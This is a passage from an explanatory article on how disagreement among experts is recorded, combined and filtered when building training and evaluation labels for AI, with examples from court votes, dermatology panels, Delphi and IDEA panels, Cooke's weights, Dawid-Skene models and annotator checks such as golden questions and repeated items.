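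For a 5–2 vote, such a network would have seven outputs, five trained toward "violation" and two toward "no violation". Averaging the outputs recovers the vote share, and the individual outputs predict which judges will dissent. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues report that, on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, their model's uncertainty tracked disagreement between annotators better than traditional estimates did.

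Training on each expert requires enough labels from each one to reveal their habits. If the shared part of the model produces 768 numbers, a common size for small language models, each yes-or-no output has 769 weights to learn. The experts in the business study gave about 115 scores each, spread over several qualities. Judges cast more votes, but few are informative. Based on the split-vote figures, a typical judge dissents on about 1.6% of allegations, or eight times in 500 votes. Xu and colleagues chose not to model individual judges' ideologies, partly because judges serve limited terms and sit in changing groups.

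If a developer needs only the vote share, modelling individuals may not be worth the effort. In Kurniawan and colleagues' comparison, averaging separate predictions for each annotator generally did worse than the two simple methods. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and trains one model per group. This did better than both majority labels and individual models, though on subjective language tasks rather than professional work. Grouping gives each model more data, but an expert who agrees with nobody is likely to end up in a group that doesn't represent them.

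### Who chooses the jury

Once a model can predict individual experts, someone has to decide which predictions to use. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the model's user choose by allocating jury seats to annotators with particular characteristics. The system repeatedly draws juries that fit this allocation and predicts each juror's verdict. It averages the verdicts within each jury, then takes the median of those averages.

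The makeup of the jury can decide the outcome. Suppose a model predicts average support for plan A of 0.8 among surgeons and 0.3 among physicians. For the same patient and hospital data, a jury of eight surgeons and four physicians gives plan A an average of 0.63, while a jury of four surgeons and eight physicians gives it 0.47.

This is more open than a majority label, which also depends on who took part but doesn't show it. But it also makes it easy to try different juries until one gives the desired answer. A hospital that earns more from operations shouldn't be able to add surgeons after seeing the verdict. It would be safer to fix the seats in advance, publish them and report how the verdict changes under other reasonable juries. When a choice depends on values, the patient has the best claim to decide whose priorities count. The patient has a much weaker claim to pick the experts who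 estimate the risk of an injury, because that risk doesn't depend on what the patient wants.

Models of individual experts also raise a privacy problem that vote shares mostly avoid. A model trained on one doctor's labels can estimate what she would say about patients she has never seen. Her employer could use it to look for unusual opinions, and a lawyer could use it to find an expert witness likely to help their side. Replacing names with code numbers gives limited protection in a small field. For example, only four experts scored the materials-chemistry ideas, and colleagues who knew their backgrounds might recognise them.

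Judges are a different case because they exercise public power and their votes are already public. Even so, Xu and colleagues warn that applicants could exploit patterns in the court's disagreements to shape their cases. They add that the court could use the same patterns to check whether it applies the law consistently.

### Preserving disagreement for its own sake

Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) for legitimate disagreement, as opposed to mistakes. In their 2025 position paper comparing preference data with court rulings, Xu and colleagues describe how researchers first treated such variation as noise to remove and later as a signal that improves models. They argue that it should now count as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), because it reflects the plurality of human values and because language models influence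 the decisions and political beliefs of very many people.

Why someone values variation matters when keeping disagreement makes a model score worse. In the split-vote study, soft labels lowered LegalBERT's average score on split cases from 53.7 to 46.2, though with so few cases the drop may be due to chance. If the drop were confirmed, someone who values variation only as a signal would see a reason to go back to majority labels. Someone who values it for itself would not, and could add that the score is biased because it counts agreement with the majority as success.

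Some variation in labels comes from errors, such as misreading a chart, and Xu and colleagues exclude errors from the variation they want to preserve. But errors can be hard to distinguish from real disagreement. In one of their examples, 100 people judged whether "Technological advances generally come in waves" implies that advances in electronics come in waves. Eighty-two said it did, 17 were unsure and one said the sentences contradicted each other. The 17 had reason to be unsure, since what is generally true of technology may not be true of electronics. The single vote for contradiction could be an unusual reading or a misclick, and we can't tell which from the label alone.

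The argument for preserving variation as an end in itself is strongest when annotators speak for the public, for example about which jokes are offensive. It is weaker for professionals, whom people consult because they know more. The reason to keep four specialists' support for plan B is that the plan may turn out to be right or may suit a patient with different priorities.

Written reasons, like those GDPval's graders gave, can help separate errors from legitimate differences. Xu and colleagues cite work in which annotators' explanations did this, though not in every case.

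## Skin diagnoses by panel: combining judgments by rule, discussion or track record

Dermatologists routinely name several possible diagnoses and rank them, whereas a judge votes for one outcome. They seldom biopsy a rash to confirm the diagnosis, so the ranked list, or differential diagnosis, guides what they do next. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, used such lists to train a Google system that suggests diagnoses from photographs and a medical history.

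### Three ranked lists become one distribution

For each test case, three US dermatologists worked separately. Each listed up to three diagnoses and gave each one a confidence from 1 to 5, which determined its rank. The first diagnosis on a list got a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. Liu and colleagues added up each diagnosis's weights across the three lists and divided by the total for all diagnoses.

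Suppose the first dermatologist lists eczema, psoriasis and tinea (a fungal infection), the second lists psoriasis and then eczema, and the third lists only tinea.

| Diagnosis | First dermatologist | Second | Third | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 1 | 1/2 | – | 1.50 | 35% |
| Psoriasis | 1/2 | 1 | – | 1.50 | 35% |
| Tinea | 1/3 | – | 1 | 1.33 | 31% |

A majority vote on first choices would have no winner here. The shares keep all three diagnoses, which matters for treatment. Liu and colleagues explain that a steroid cream is a reasonable first treatment for eczema or psoriasis but can make tinea worse. A doctor who knows that tinea is possible can test for fungus first.

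The formula gives more weight to dermatologists who write longer lists. The first dermatologist contributes 1.83 of the 4.33 points and the third only 1. If the developer scaled each list to the same total before adding them, tinea would come first with 39%, ahead of psoriasis with 31% and eczema with 29%. It is hard to say which version is better, because a short list may mean the dermatologist was certain or in a hurry.

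The shares also aren't probabilities of disease. A dermatologist who is almost sure that a mole is harmless may still list melanoma second, as a precaution. Only the order counts, so that list alone would give melanoma a share of 33%, the same as a list from someone who thinks the two diagnoses are nearly equally likely.

The shares also don't show whether the doubt is one dermatologist's or a disagreement between several. If two dermatologists list only eczema and a third lists only psoriasis, the result is 67% to 33%. A single dermatologist who lists eczema and then psoriasis gives the same split. *Model Evaluations under Uncertain Ground Truth*, a talk summary from Warwick Business School, makes the general point that one list reflects one expert's uncertainty, while several lists add disagreement between experts. Between one and 29 dermatologists reviewed each case in the Google training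 data, so the system could have learned from both kinds of target with no way to tell them apart.

### How much a second panel would change

Liu and colleagues had a second panel of three dermatologists review 620 of the test cases. The two panels gave the same first diagnosis in 71% of cases, compared with 58% for two individual dermatologists, one from each panel. Combining three opinions therefore makes the diagnosis more stable, but the second panel still gave a different first diagnosis in more than a quarter of cases.

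These figures are based on 421 separate conditions. With the 27 categories the Google system uses, the two panels matched 73% of the time, so it is better to compare the system's score with 73% than with 100%. On the 963 cases from which the 620 came, the system's first diagnosis matched the panel's 67% of the time, compared with 63% for dermatologists outside the panel and 45% for primary care physicians.

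When Liu and colleagues accepted a match with any of the three panel members, the outside dermatologists' average accuracy rose from 63% to 77% and the system's from 67% to 80%. So more than a third of the outside dermatologists' answers first counted as wrong were diagnoses that someone on the panel had also given.

The panels may agree more than dermatologists in general would. To join, a dermatologist had to grade 147 practice cases, and their lists of diagnoses had to include the leading diagnosis of three experienced colleagues more than 60% of the time. This keeps out careless graders, but it could also keep out a competent one who diagnoses some cases differently.

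### Training on one dermatologist or on four

Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis*, tested how a model is affected when its training labels come from one expert instead of several. Basal cell carcinoma is a common skin cancer. Four dermatologists looked at magnified images of skin lesions and marked which of seven visible patterns, such as ulceration or branching blood vessels, each lesion showed.

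The dermatologists agreed almost perfectly on which of 204 test lesions were carcinomas, with a kappa above 0.9, but much less on the patterns. On average, two dermatologists marked exactly the same patterns in only 128 of the 204 images.

The researchers then trained the same network twice on 1,230 other images, once with one dermatologist's labels and once with labels pooled from all four. The two versions found exactly the same patterns in 55.5% of the test images and differed on two or more patterns in almost 13%. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between training runs, which the researchers could have measured by training twice on the same labels.

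The pooling method mattered much less. Majority voting and a method that estimates each dermatologist's error rate gave identical labels for 200 of the 204 images. Both reduced the influence of the fourth dermatologist, who often disagreed with the other three. It is unclear whether that was an improvement, because a biopsy can show whether a lesion is a carcinoma but not which of these patterns a dermatologist should have seen.

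### Scores on cases that divide the panel

A low score may be weak evidence about the person or model being tested if the reference answer comes from a divided panel. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version of the Google system on cases from Stanford and compared it with the Stanford dermatologists who had assessed the patients. Three panel dermatologists supplied the reference answer, and an answer counted as correct if its top three diagnoses included the panel's first.

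| Panel's first diagnoses | System, clinic photos | Dermatologists, clinic photos | System, patients' photos | Dermatologists, patients' photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 82% | 92% | 72% | 95% |
| Two agreed | 75% | 75% | 76% | 87% |
| None agreed | 63% | 62% | 62% | 73% |

With photographs taken in a clinic, the dermatologists were ten percentage points ahead of the system when the panel was unanimous and level with it when the panel disagreed. With photographs taken by patients, their lead was 23 points when the panel was unanimous and 11 when it disagreed. An average over all cases would understate the dermatologists' lead on the unanimous ones.

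Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, explain this pattern by comparing experts with a coin toss. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the majority answer serves as the reference. If 90% of experts give that answer, another expert should match it about 90% of the time, and a coin toss 50% of the time. If only 60% of experts give it, the new expert's expected score falls to 60%, while the coin's stays at 50%. On 100 such cases, the expert has only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more. When experts split evenly, the expert and the coin both have an expected score of 50%.

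They checked the argument on 500 chest X-rays, using labels from five radiologists as the reference. Three other radiologists and several AI models then took the test. One task was to spot devices such as tubes and pacemakers. On X-rays where the first five radiologists had all agreed, the other three averaged 98% accuracy and Gemini 3 scored 72%. Where the five had split three to two, the other three averaged 67% and Gemini 3 scored 62%.

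The claim that such scores can't separate experts from guessers is strictly true only for an even split. If experts score 60% and guessers 50%, a test of 100 cases could easily mislead, but a test of several thousand would show the difference clearly. Dermatologists also choose from hundreds of conditions rather than two. Someone picking three at random would almost never include the panel's first diagnosis, while the Stanford dermatologists included it 62% of the time on clinic photographs, even when all three panel members disagreed. Random guessers are therefore less of a problem than a mediocre model that has narrowed the choice to a few plausible diagnoses.

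A model can outscore every expert on such a test without being better at diagnosis. If specialists split 60/40 on each case, a model that always gives the majority answer scores 100%, while the average specialist scores 60%.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, which is easy and clearly useful. They give most weight to cases on which experts agree. That makes sense for testing basic competence, but it leaves open how to judge a model on contested cases.

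### Testing a model against the dermatologist it might replace

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) made the comparison fairer by holding out one panel member at a time. It combined the other two members' lists, using the same rank weights, into a reference for both the held-out dermatologist and three inexpensive general-purpose models. If the dermatologist had listed two diagnoses, it cut each model's answer to two as well. With 78 cases and three dermatologists per case, this gave 234 comparisons.

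The held-out dermatologist's first diagnosis matched the other two dermatologists' leading diagnosis 28.6% of the time, compared with 29.1% for the best model, Gemini 3 Flash. On an easier measure, whether any listed diagnosis appeared on either colleague's list, the dermatologist led by 74.4% to 68.4%. When the two colleagues name entirely different diagnoses, their first choices tie and the choice of reference is arbitrary, which suggests giving the second result more weight.

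The 78 cases were harder than average because the public dataset merged the three dermatologists' diagnoses into one list without recording who wrote which. Dolphin and Knowles knew that each person's diagnoses ran from most to least confident, so they treated every rise in confidence as the start of a new person's list. This produced three valid lists for only 78 of the 318 usable cases. If the dataset had included a code number for each dermatologist, they could have separated the lists in the other 240 cases too.

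The models' confidence did not help identify contested cases. Each model's average confidence in its first diagnosis was 4.1 to 4.2 on the usual five-point scale, and it barely varied with the dermatologists' confidence. A clinic that referred cases to a doctor when the model's confidence was low would therefore miss many of the cases where a second opinion matters most.

### Treating the reference answer as uncertain

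Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really ‘True’?*, warn against treating labels as objective when the knowledge behind them is uncertain. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, divide that uncertainty in dermatology into annotation uncertainty, which comes from having too few reliable opinions, and inherent uncertainty, which comes from limits on what anyone can observe. For example, a photograph may not show whether a rash is fungal.

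For the patient with shares of 35%, 35% and 31%, asking thirty dermatologists instead of three would reduce the first kind. A developer who can't afford that can estimate how much the shares could vary by repeatedly drawing three lists at random from the three available, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the shares each time. Tinea's share is 100% if the draw picks the third dermatologist's list three times, and zero if it picks the second dermatologist's list three times. More opinions would narrow this range, but only a fungal test would settle what the patient has.

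A related paper, *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023), studies models that handle uncertainty by returning a set of diagnoses, with a guarantee that the set includes the correct one at least, say, 90% of the time. To build such sets, a developer takes cases with known reference answers and notes the probability the model gave each reference answer. The developer then finds a cutoff that about 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new patient, the model lists every diagnosis whose probability reaches the cutoff.

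The guarantee covers only the kind of answer used to set the cutoff. Suppose specialists split 60/40 between plans A and B for every patient, and the model gives the plans probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the reference is the majority label, the answer is always A, with probability 0.6, so the cutoff is 0.6 and the model lists only plan A. That list always includes the majority label, but it includes the choice of a randomly picked specialist only 60% of the time.

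Stutz and colleagues correct this by randomly drawing several reference answers for each case, in proportion to the share of experts who chose each answer. In the example, 40% of the draws are plan B, which the model gives a probability of 0.4. To cover 90% of the draws, the cutoff has to fall to 0.4, so the model lists both plans. On real skin cases, when the researchers used majority labels, sets designed to cover 72% of answers fell about ten percentage points short of that target for the experts' opinions, and the new method closed the gap.

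The corrected guarantee still concerns what dermatologists would say, not what the patient has. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that no method can guarantee more when nobody has observed the true diagnosis.

### What discussion adds

The main argument for adjudication meetings is that a colleague can point out something a panel member overlooked, which is impossible when a formula combines the judgments. The experts first judge each case alone. Those who disagree then review it together, compare reasons, and continue until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. In a cheaper form of adjudication, a third expert decides.

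Discussion works well when graders can point to the evidence in the image. *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018) compared majority votes on retinal photographs with verdicts reached by discussion. When the two differed, the most common reason was that graders had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels (36% of cases). Image artifacts caused another 20% of the differences. Most of these were oversights, and correcting them improves the labels.

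Elangovan and colleagues argue that a tie-breaker who works alone adds only one more opinion, since a different tie-breaker might have ruled the other way. If two dermatologists disagree and a third sides with the first, the record should show two against one instead of a settled diagnosis.

Discussion can also produce agreement for bad reasons. A junior doctor may defer to a professor, or the last person to disagree may give in because they want to go home. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to prevent this by keeping the experts apart. They send their answers and reasons to a facilitator, who returns an anonymous summary of the group's answers. The experts can then revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the facilitator reports the median answer or the share of experts who agree.

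Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on the Delphi method in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi is better than other structured procedures. Many of these experiments used students answering general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence about specialists.

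Anonymity in a Delphi panel doesn't remove the pressure to conform, because each expert still sees where the group stands. Suppose everyone moves halfway toward the average between rounds without learning anything. The spread of their answers halves, but the average doesn't change. A shrinking spread is therefore not evidence that the panel has found the right answer. The written reasons are more informative, because they show whether experts changed their answers in response to an argument or a study they hadn't known about.

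Medical Delphi panels often count a recommendation as agreed only if a fixed share of members, such as 75%, support it. Under that rule, plan A's 60% support would count as no consensus. Reporting no consensus is more honest than giving a majority label, provided the panel publishes the split.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the discussion but drops the goal of agreement. Each expert first privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The group then sees everyone's answers without names and discusses them with a facilitator. Afterwards each expert privately makes a second estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

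The specialists might be asked how many of 100 patients like theirs the operation would injure. Discussion could reveal that one surgeon counted every infection as an injury and another counted only permanent damage. Once they agree on a definition, much of their disagreement may disappear without anyone conceding.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the IDEA protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and scored their estimates once the outcomes were known. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and both improved in the second round. The protocol suits questions with a numerical answer that someone can eventually check, unlike "Which plan is better?", which has no outcome to score answers against.

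### Weights from a track record

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who have judged their own uncertainty accurately on test questions. Experts answer these alongside the real questions. There are often ten or more, from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers but the experts don't.

For each question, an expert gives three numbers. The true value should fall below the first 5% of the time, below the second 50% of the time and below the third 95% of the time. These numbers create four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If s is the share of answers that actually fall in a range and p is the share that should, the analyst calculates:

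2 × (number of questions) × (sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s/p))

A chi-squared test with three degrees of freedom then turns this result into a calibration score, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A second score, informativeness, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

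Suppose three experts answer 20 test questions. The informativeness scores are made up for the example.

| Expert | True answers in each range | Calibration | Informativeness | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 86% |
| Bolder | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Boldest | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | under 0.1% |

The second expert's ranges missed six true values instead of the expected two, so that expert lost most of their influence. One expert now dominates the result. This is fine if the test questions measure the right skill, but with only 20 questions, luck also affects the scores.

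Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the method on 33 professional studies. They set the experts' weights using some of the test questions and scored the combined judgments on the others. On a measure that combines calibration and informativeness, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weights did better on calibration alone. The comparison covers only questions with known answers, so applying it to the questions that matter assumes that experts are about as good at those.

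Suitable test questions can be hard to find in dermatology. Biopsies are the obvious source, and in the carcinoma study 91 of the 204 lesions had one. But all four dermatologists had called every one of those 91 lesions a carcinoma, and the biopsies confirmed 88. Their records on these lesions are identical, so they give no reason to weight one dermatologist's judgment more than another's. The dermatologists did differ on the visual patterns, but there is no later result to check those judgments against. Doctors also seldom biopsy rashes, and pathologists often disagree about borderline moles.

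Performance weights are more promising for risk estimates, where follow-up shows how often the predicted event happens.

### Matching the procedure to the disagreement

Meetings are too expensive for most training data. Liu and colleagues collected nearly 65,000 dermatologist reviews, and only an automatic rule can combine that many. A developer could use the rank rule for every case and discuss only those where the dermatologists' lists overlap little. Keeping the labels from before and after discussion would help distinguish errors from contested cases. If a six-to-four split becomes ten to nothing once someone points out a shadow on the scan, the split probably came from an error. If it is still six to four after everyone has heard the arguments, the case is more likely to be contested.

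The remaining disagreement may be about values, which none of these procedures can resolve. Suppose the ten specialists follow the IDEA protocol and agree on every number. The operation cures 80 of 100 patients and injures 10, while the drugs cure 60 and injure 2. The operation therefore cures 20 more patients and injures 8 more. It is the better choice only if an injury is less than 2.5 times as bad as a missed cure, and the specialists can still split six to four on whether it is.

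The four might join the majority after more Delphi rounds, but the record would then show agreement on a fact when they had only given up a priority. Cooke's weights don't help either, because they measure only how well an expert estimates facts. For training, the agreed rates and the break-even figure of 2.5 are more useful than a consensus label, because they let a model explain which plan suits which patient.

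## Scoring annotators by agreement: what happens to the dissenting expert

A rule for combining judgments applies only to the experts a developer has kept. Developers often measure how well each person agrees with others to decide whom to hire, whom to pay a bonus and whom to drop.

### The usual checks

InstructGPT is the best-known early case of selecting annotators partly by agreement. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag sensitive text, rank model answers and write demonstrations. The researchers also labelled the material themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They aimed for 75% agreement and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the demonstrations, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgment. The Google skin project screened its dermatologists in much the same way, comparing their diagnoses with those of three experienced colleagues.

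*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes a further step, in which developers pick "super-raters" who agree closely with experts and then enlarge the group in rounds. If the first experts all answer contested cases the same way, each round will probably add more people who answer them that way.

Once work has started, developers often give several people the same items. *Beyond the Explicit* (2026), a study of harm in short videos, had each video labeled independently by three of its ten annotators and settled any differences by vote. The researchers then calculated Fleiss' kappa on a sample of 1,600. The same ten people had collected the videos and helped define the categories, so the kappa measures how uniformly the team applied its own definitions, not whether outsiders would accept them.

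Another common check is the golden question, an item with a known answer that the developer hides among the ordinary items. Annotators who miss too many may lose a bonus or their place on the project.

### How a 90% cutoff removes a whole school

Suppose every expert gives the same answer on 80% of a project's items. The other 20% divide the profession into two schools, with 60% of experts in one and 40% in the other, and each expert always follows their own school. The developer compares each expert with randomly chosen colleagues:

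majority school: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92

minority school: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88

If the developer keeps only people who score at least 90%, this removes the whole minority school. Average agreement rises from 90.4% to 100%, and the project looks much better run. But the majority label on every item stays the same, so the labels are no more accurate, and the data no longer record the disagreement between the schools.

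In practice, chance affects which experts a cutoff removes. With 100 comparisons per expert, it would remove about 18% of the majority school and 67% of the minority. With 1,000 comparisons, it would remove about 1% of the majority and 97% of the minority. A developer who measures agreement more precisely therefore excludes more of the minority.

Experts who know about the cutoff can meet it by giving the majority's answer on contested items. Doing so raises a minority expert's score from 88% to 92%, so the developer keeps the expert without learning what they actually think about those items.

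Most professions don't divide this neatly, so filtering their annotators by agreement may achieve little. In HealthBench, excluding seven outlying physicians hardly changed the disagreement rate.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A developer can give less weight to annotators who seem unreliable instead of dropping them. Dawid and Skene (1979) were motivated by errors in patient records. Their method, described in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimates how often each observer makes each kind of error, even when nobody knows the true answer. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* describes software that applies the method to anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health and dentists' assessments of teeth.

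The method estimates the true answers and the error rates in turn:

1. Take the majority answer as a first guess at the truth for each case.
2. Count how often each expert gives each answer when the presumed truth is A, and when it is B.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that the truth is A for each case. The weight for A is the share of A cases multiplied by each expert's chance of giving the answer they gave if the truth is A. The weight for B works the same way.
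4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

The calculation assumes that each case has one true answer and that, given that answer, the experts make their errors independently. The guide to Stan, a statistics program, combines both assumptions in one formula, which multiplies the experts' probabilities for each possible true answer and then adds up the results.

Suppose ten specialists, six from the majority school and four from the minority, each see the same 1,000 patients. All ten choose plan A for 400 patients and plan B for another 400. For the remaining 200, the six choose A and the four choose B.

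The first guess at the truth is therefore A for 600 patients and B for 400. By that standard the six are never wrong, while the four miss 200 of the 600 A cases. The method treats their consistent school of thought as a series of mistakes, with an error rate of one third. Even if we allow the six an error rate of 1%, the next step gives odds of more than ten billion to one that A is the true answer for a contested patient.

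The error rates also affect new panels. If one majority specialist chooses A for a new patient and two minority specialists choose B, the method favours A by more than 16 to 1, although B won the vote. Outweighing one majority specialist would take five from the minority. Unlike Cooke's weights, which come from questions with known answers, these come only from agreement.

The votes do contain evidence that the errors aren't independent. If each of the four missed A at random a third of the time, all four would miss it together for about 7 of the 600 patients. They did so for 200. A developer who looks for such coincidences can detect a school of thought. A model with a third kind of case, "contested", would fit these votes perfectly.

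Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, criticise the 1979 model for not reproducing how ratings are distributed in practice. They add item features such as difficulty and how easy the answer is to guess. A hard case, instead of a bad expert, can then explain some dissent, but the model still infers one consensus category per item.

### Stable rankings

Developers also use annotators' verdicts to rank AI systems, and the ranking can change depending on who the annotators are. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) fit a similar error-rate model but don't reduce each answer to a single label. If the model gives an answer a 70% chance of being correct, the answer earns 0.7 points. Partly correct answers earn partial credit. They then draw random subsets of annotators and check how much the ranking changes.

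Their largest test of disagreement used MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions on which 65 people had judged six models' answers. Pairs of annotators agreed 53% of the time. Across subsets of annotators, the standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.26 places under majority vote, 0.22 under Dawid and Skene's method and 0.20 with partial credit. With all the annotators included, the three methods ranked the models in the same order.

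There was no gain on the other datasets. On two, the ranking never changed under any method, but each dataset compared only two systems. On a small set of medical summaries with two annotators, partial credit was the least stable method, with rankings shifting by 0.59 places compared with 0.50 for the other methods.

A ranking can be stable and still be wrong. Once the 90% cutoff removes the minority school, every subset of the remaining experts ranks the systems the same way, even if the minority would have ranked them in the opposite order. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that shared training can break the independence assumption and that models like theirs could hide genuine minority views.

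### Why developers filter anyway

Some annotators do bad work, so a developer who keeps every label also keeps bad labels. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, a paid annotation platform. The user wrote that people tried to cheat the system, then complained when they lost their place and pay. An annotator can also paste each item into a chatbot and copy the answer.

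Weighting annotators by agreement helps when bad annotators make their errors independently. Bonagiri and colleagues ran simulations with known true answers and up to 40% adversarial annotators. At 40%, the squared error in the systems' scores was 0.0084 under majority vote and 0.0035 under Dawid and Skene's weighting method.

Other annotators try but misapply the rules. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 verdicts on which the human majority differed from the majority of three language models. Annotators repeatedly filed a conversation under one category when several applied, and flagged alarming words without working through the written definition. Both are errors under the project's own rules, whatever the annotators' values. But scoring by agreement could have favored the annotators who made them, because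 anyone who applied the rules correctly would have been in the minority.

Developers can filter annotators by consistency instead of agreement, but this also changes the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues split people who had rated the harmfulness of prompts into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, so dropping the others makes the labels stricter.

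In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, compared with 11 for the less consistent half. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to its headline figure of 18.6% of prompts. It also doesn't compare them with counts from a randomly chosen half, so some of the changes may come from drawing on fewer people.

The consistency measure is also questionable because it doesn't use repeated items. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of their ratings. Someone who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm therefore counts as more consistent than someone who gives 10 to a worried question about risks and 90 to a request for instructions, though the second person may have read more carefully. This could partly explain why the "inconsistent"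 annotators seemed more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering this way improves reward models.

### Golden questions, audits and bonuses

Liu, Cai and colleagues give two requirements for a golden question. Its answer must be certain, because a "wrong" answer to a question that divides people doesn't show a lack of effort. The question must also look like the ordinary items, or annotators will recognise it and concentrate only on golden questions.

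They tested the second requirement with 90 people on Prolific. Some test questions were ordinary comparisons with clear answers, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The ordinary comparisons separated good annotators from bad ones better, with a larger gap in accuracy on the rest of the work between people who got every test question right and people who missed at least one.

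To find golden questions cheaply, Liu, Cai and colleagues choose the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident. On most of the six public datasets they used, the response the model scored higher matched the human label in over 90% of the most confident tenth of comparisons. This method is risky for expert work, because reward models can be almost as confident about pairs people disagree on as about pairs they agree on. If annotators need a perfect score to pass, a single contested question marked according to the majority view removes every expert who holds the minority view. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having human experts screen the candidate questions, but this would solve the problem only if the screeners came from both schools.

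Annotators also adapt to a test. If diligent work almost guarantees the bonus, an annotator can ease off until they only just expect to pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that this makes extra questions less valuable. The randomness in who gets the bonus would shrink exponentially with the number of questions, n, if an annotator's diligence never changed, but it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) when the annotator adapts. Going from 25 questions to 100 therefore cuts this randomness by a factor of about 2.4.

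In an audit, an expert relabels part of each annotator's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal audit would need roughly 100 to 500 items per annotator to tell diligent annotators from careless ones. They point out that a company that could afford this every week could hire the experts to do the labelling, and would then need a way to assess the experts.

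Audits need so many items because many comparisons are close calls. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' model, the chance that an annotator agrees with the auditor is:

1/2 + ηc/2

Here η is the share of items the annotator does carefully instead of guessing. The number c measures how strongly the annotator and the auditor lean the same way, from −1 for opposite views to 1 for identical ones. If each would choose plan A 60% of the time, c is 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04. A careful annotator then agrees with the auditor 52% of the time, while an annotator who guesses agrees 50% of the time.

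If the annotator and the auditor belong to opposing schools, c is −1 on contested cases. A careful annotator then never agrees with the auditor, while one who guesses agrees half the time. The audit therefore scores guessing above careful work on the cases where a second school has something to add.

### Checks that spare dissent

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose asking each annotator the same questions twice and checking whether their answers match. A careful annotator who changes their mind on 5% of items would match their earlier answers 95% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who guesses. The annotator's school of thought doesn't affect this score, and the developer doesn't need an auditor.

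The table shows the results of this check and two others for the project with two schools, assuming each item has two possible answers and the experts are careful and never change their minds.

| Annotator | Agreement with colleagues | Settled questions right | Same answer when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, majority school | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Careful, minority school | 88% | 100% | 100% |
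| Majority school, guesses on one item in ten | 88% | 95% | 90.5% |
| Guesses every time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Copies a chatbot that gives the majority's answers | 92% | 100% | 100% |

The agreement score doesn't distinguish a careful dissenter from a majority annotator who guesses on a tenth of the items, but the other two checks do. None of the three checks detects an annotator who copies a chatbot's answers, and the agreement score ranks that annotator above the careful dissenter.

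Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. If the developer requires 15 matches out of 20, someone who guesses every time passes about 2% of the time, and an expert who gives the same answer 90% of the time passes about 99% of the time. Catching people who guess only occasionally takes many more repeats.

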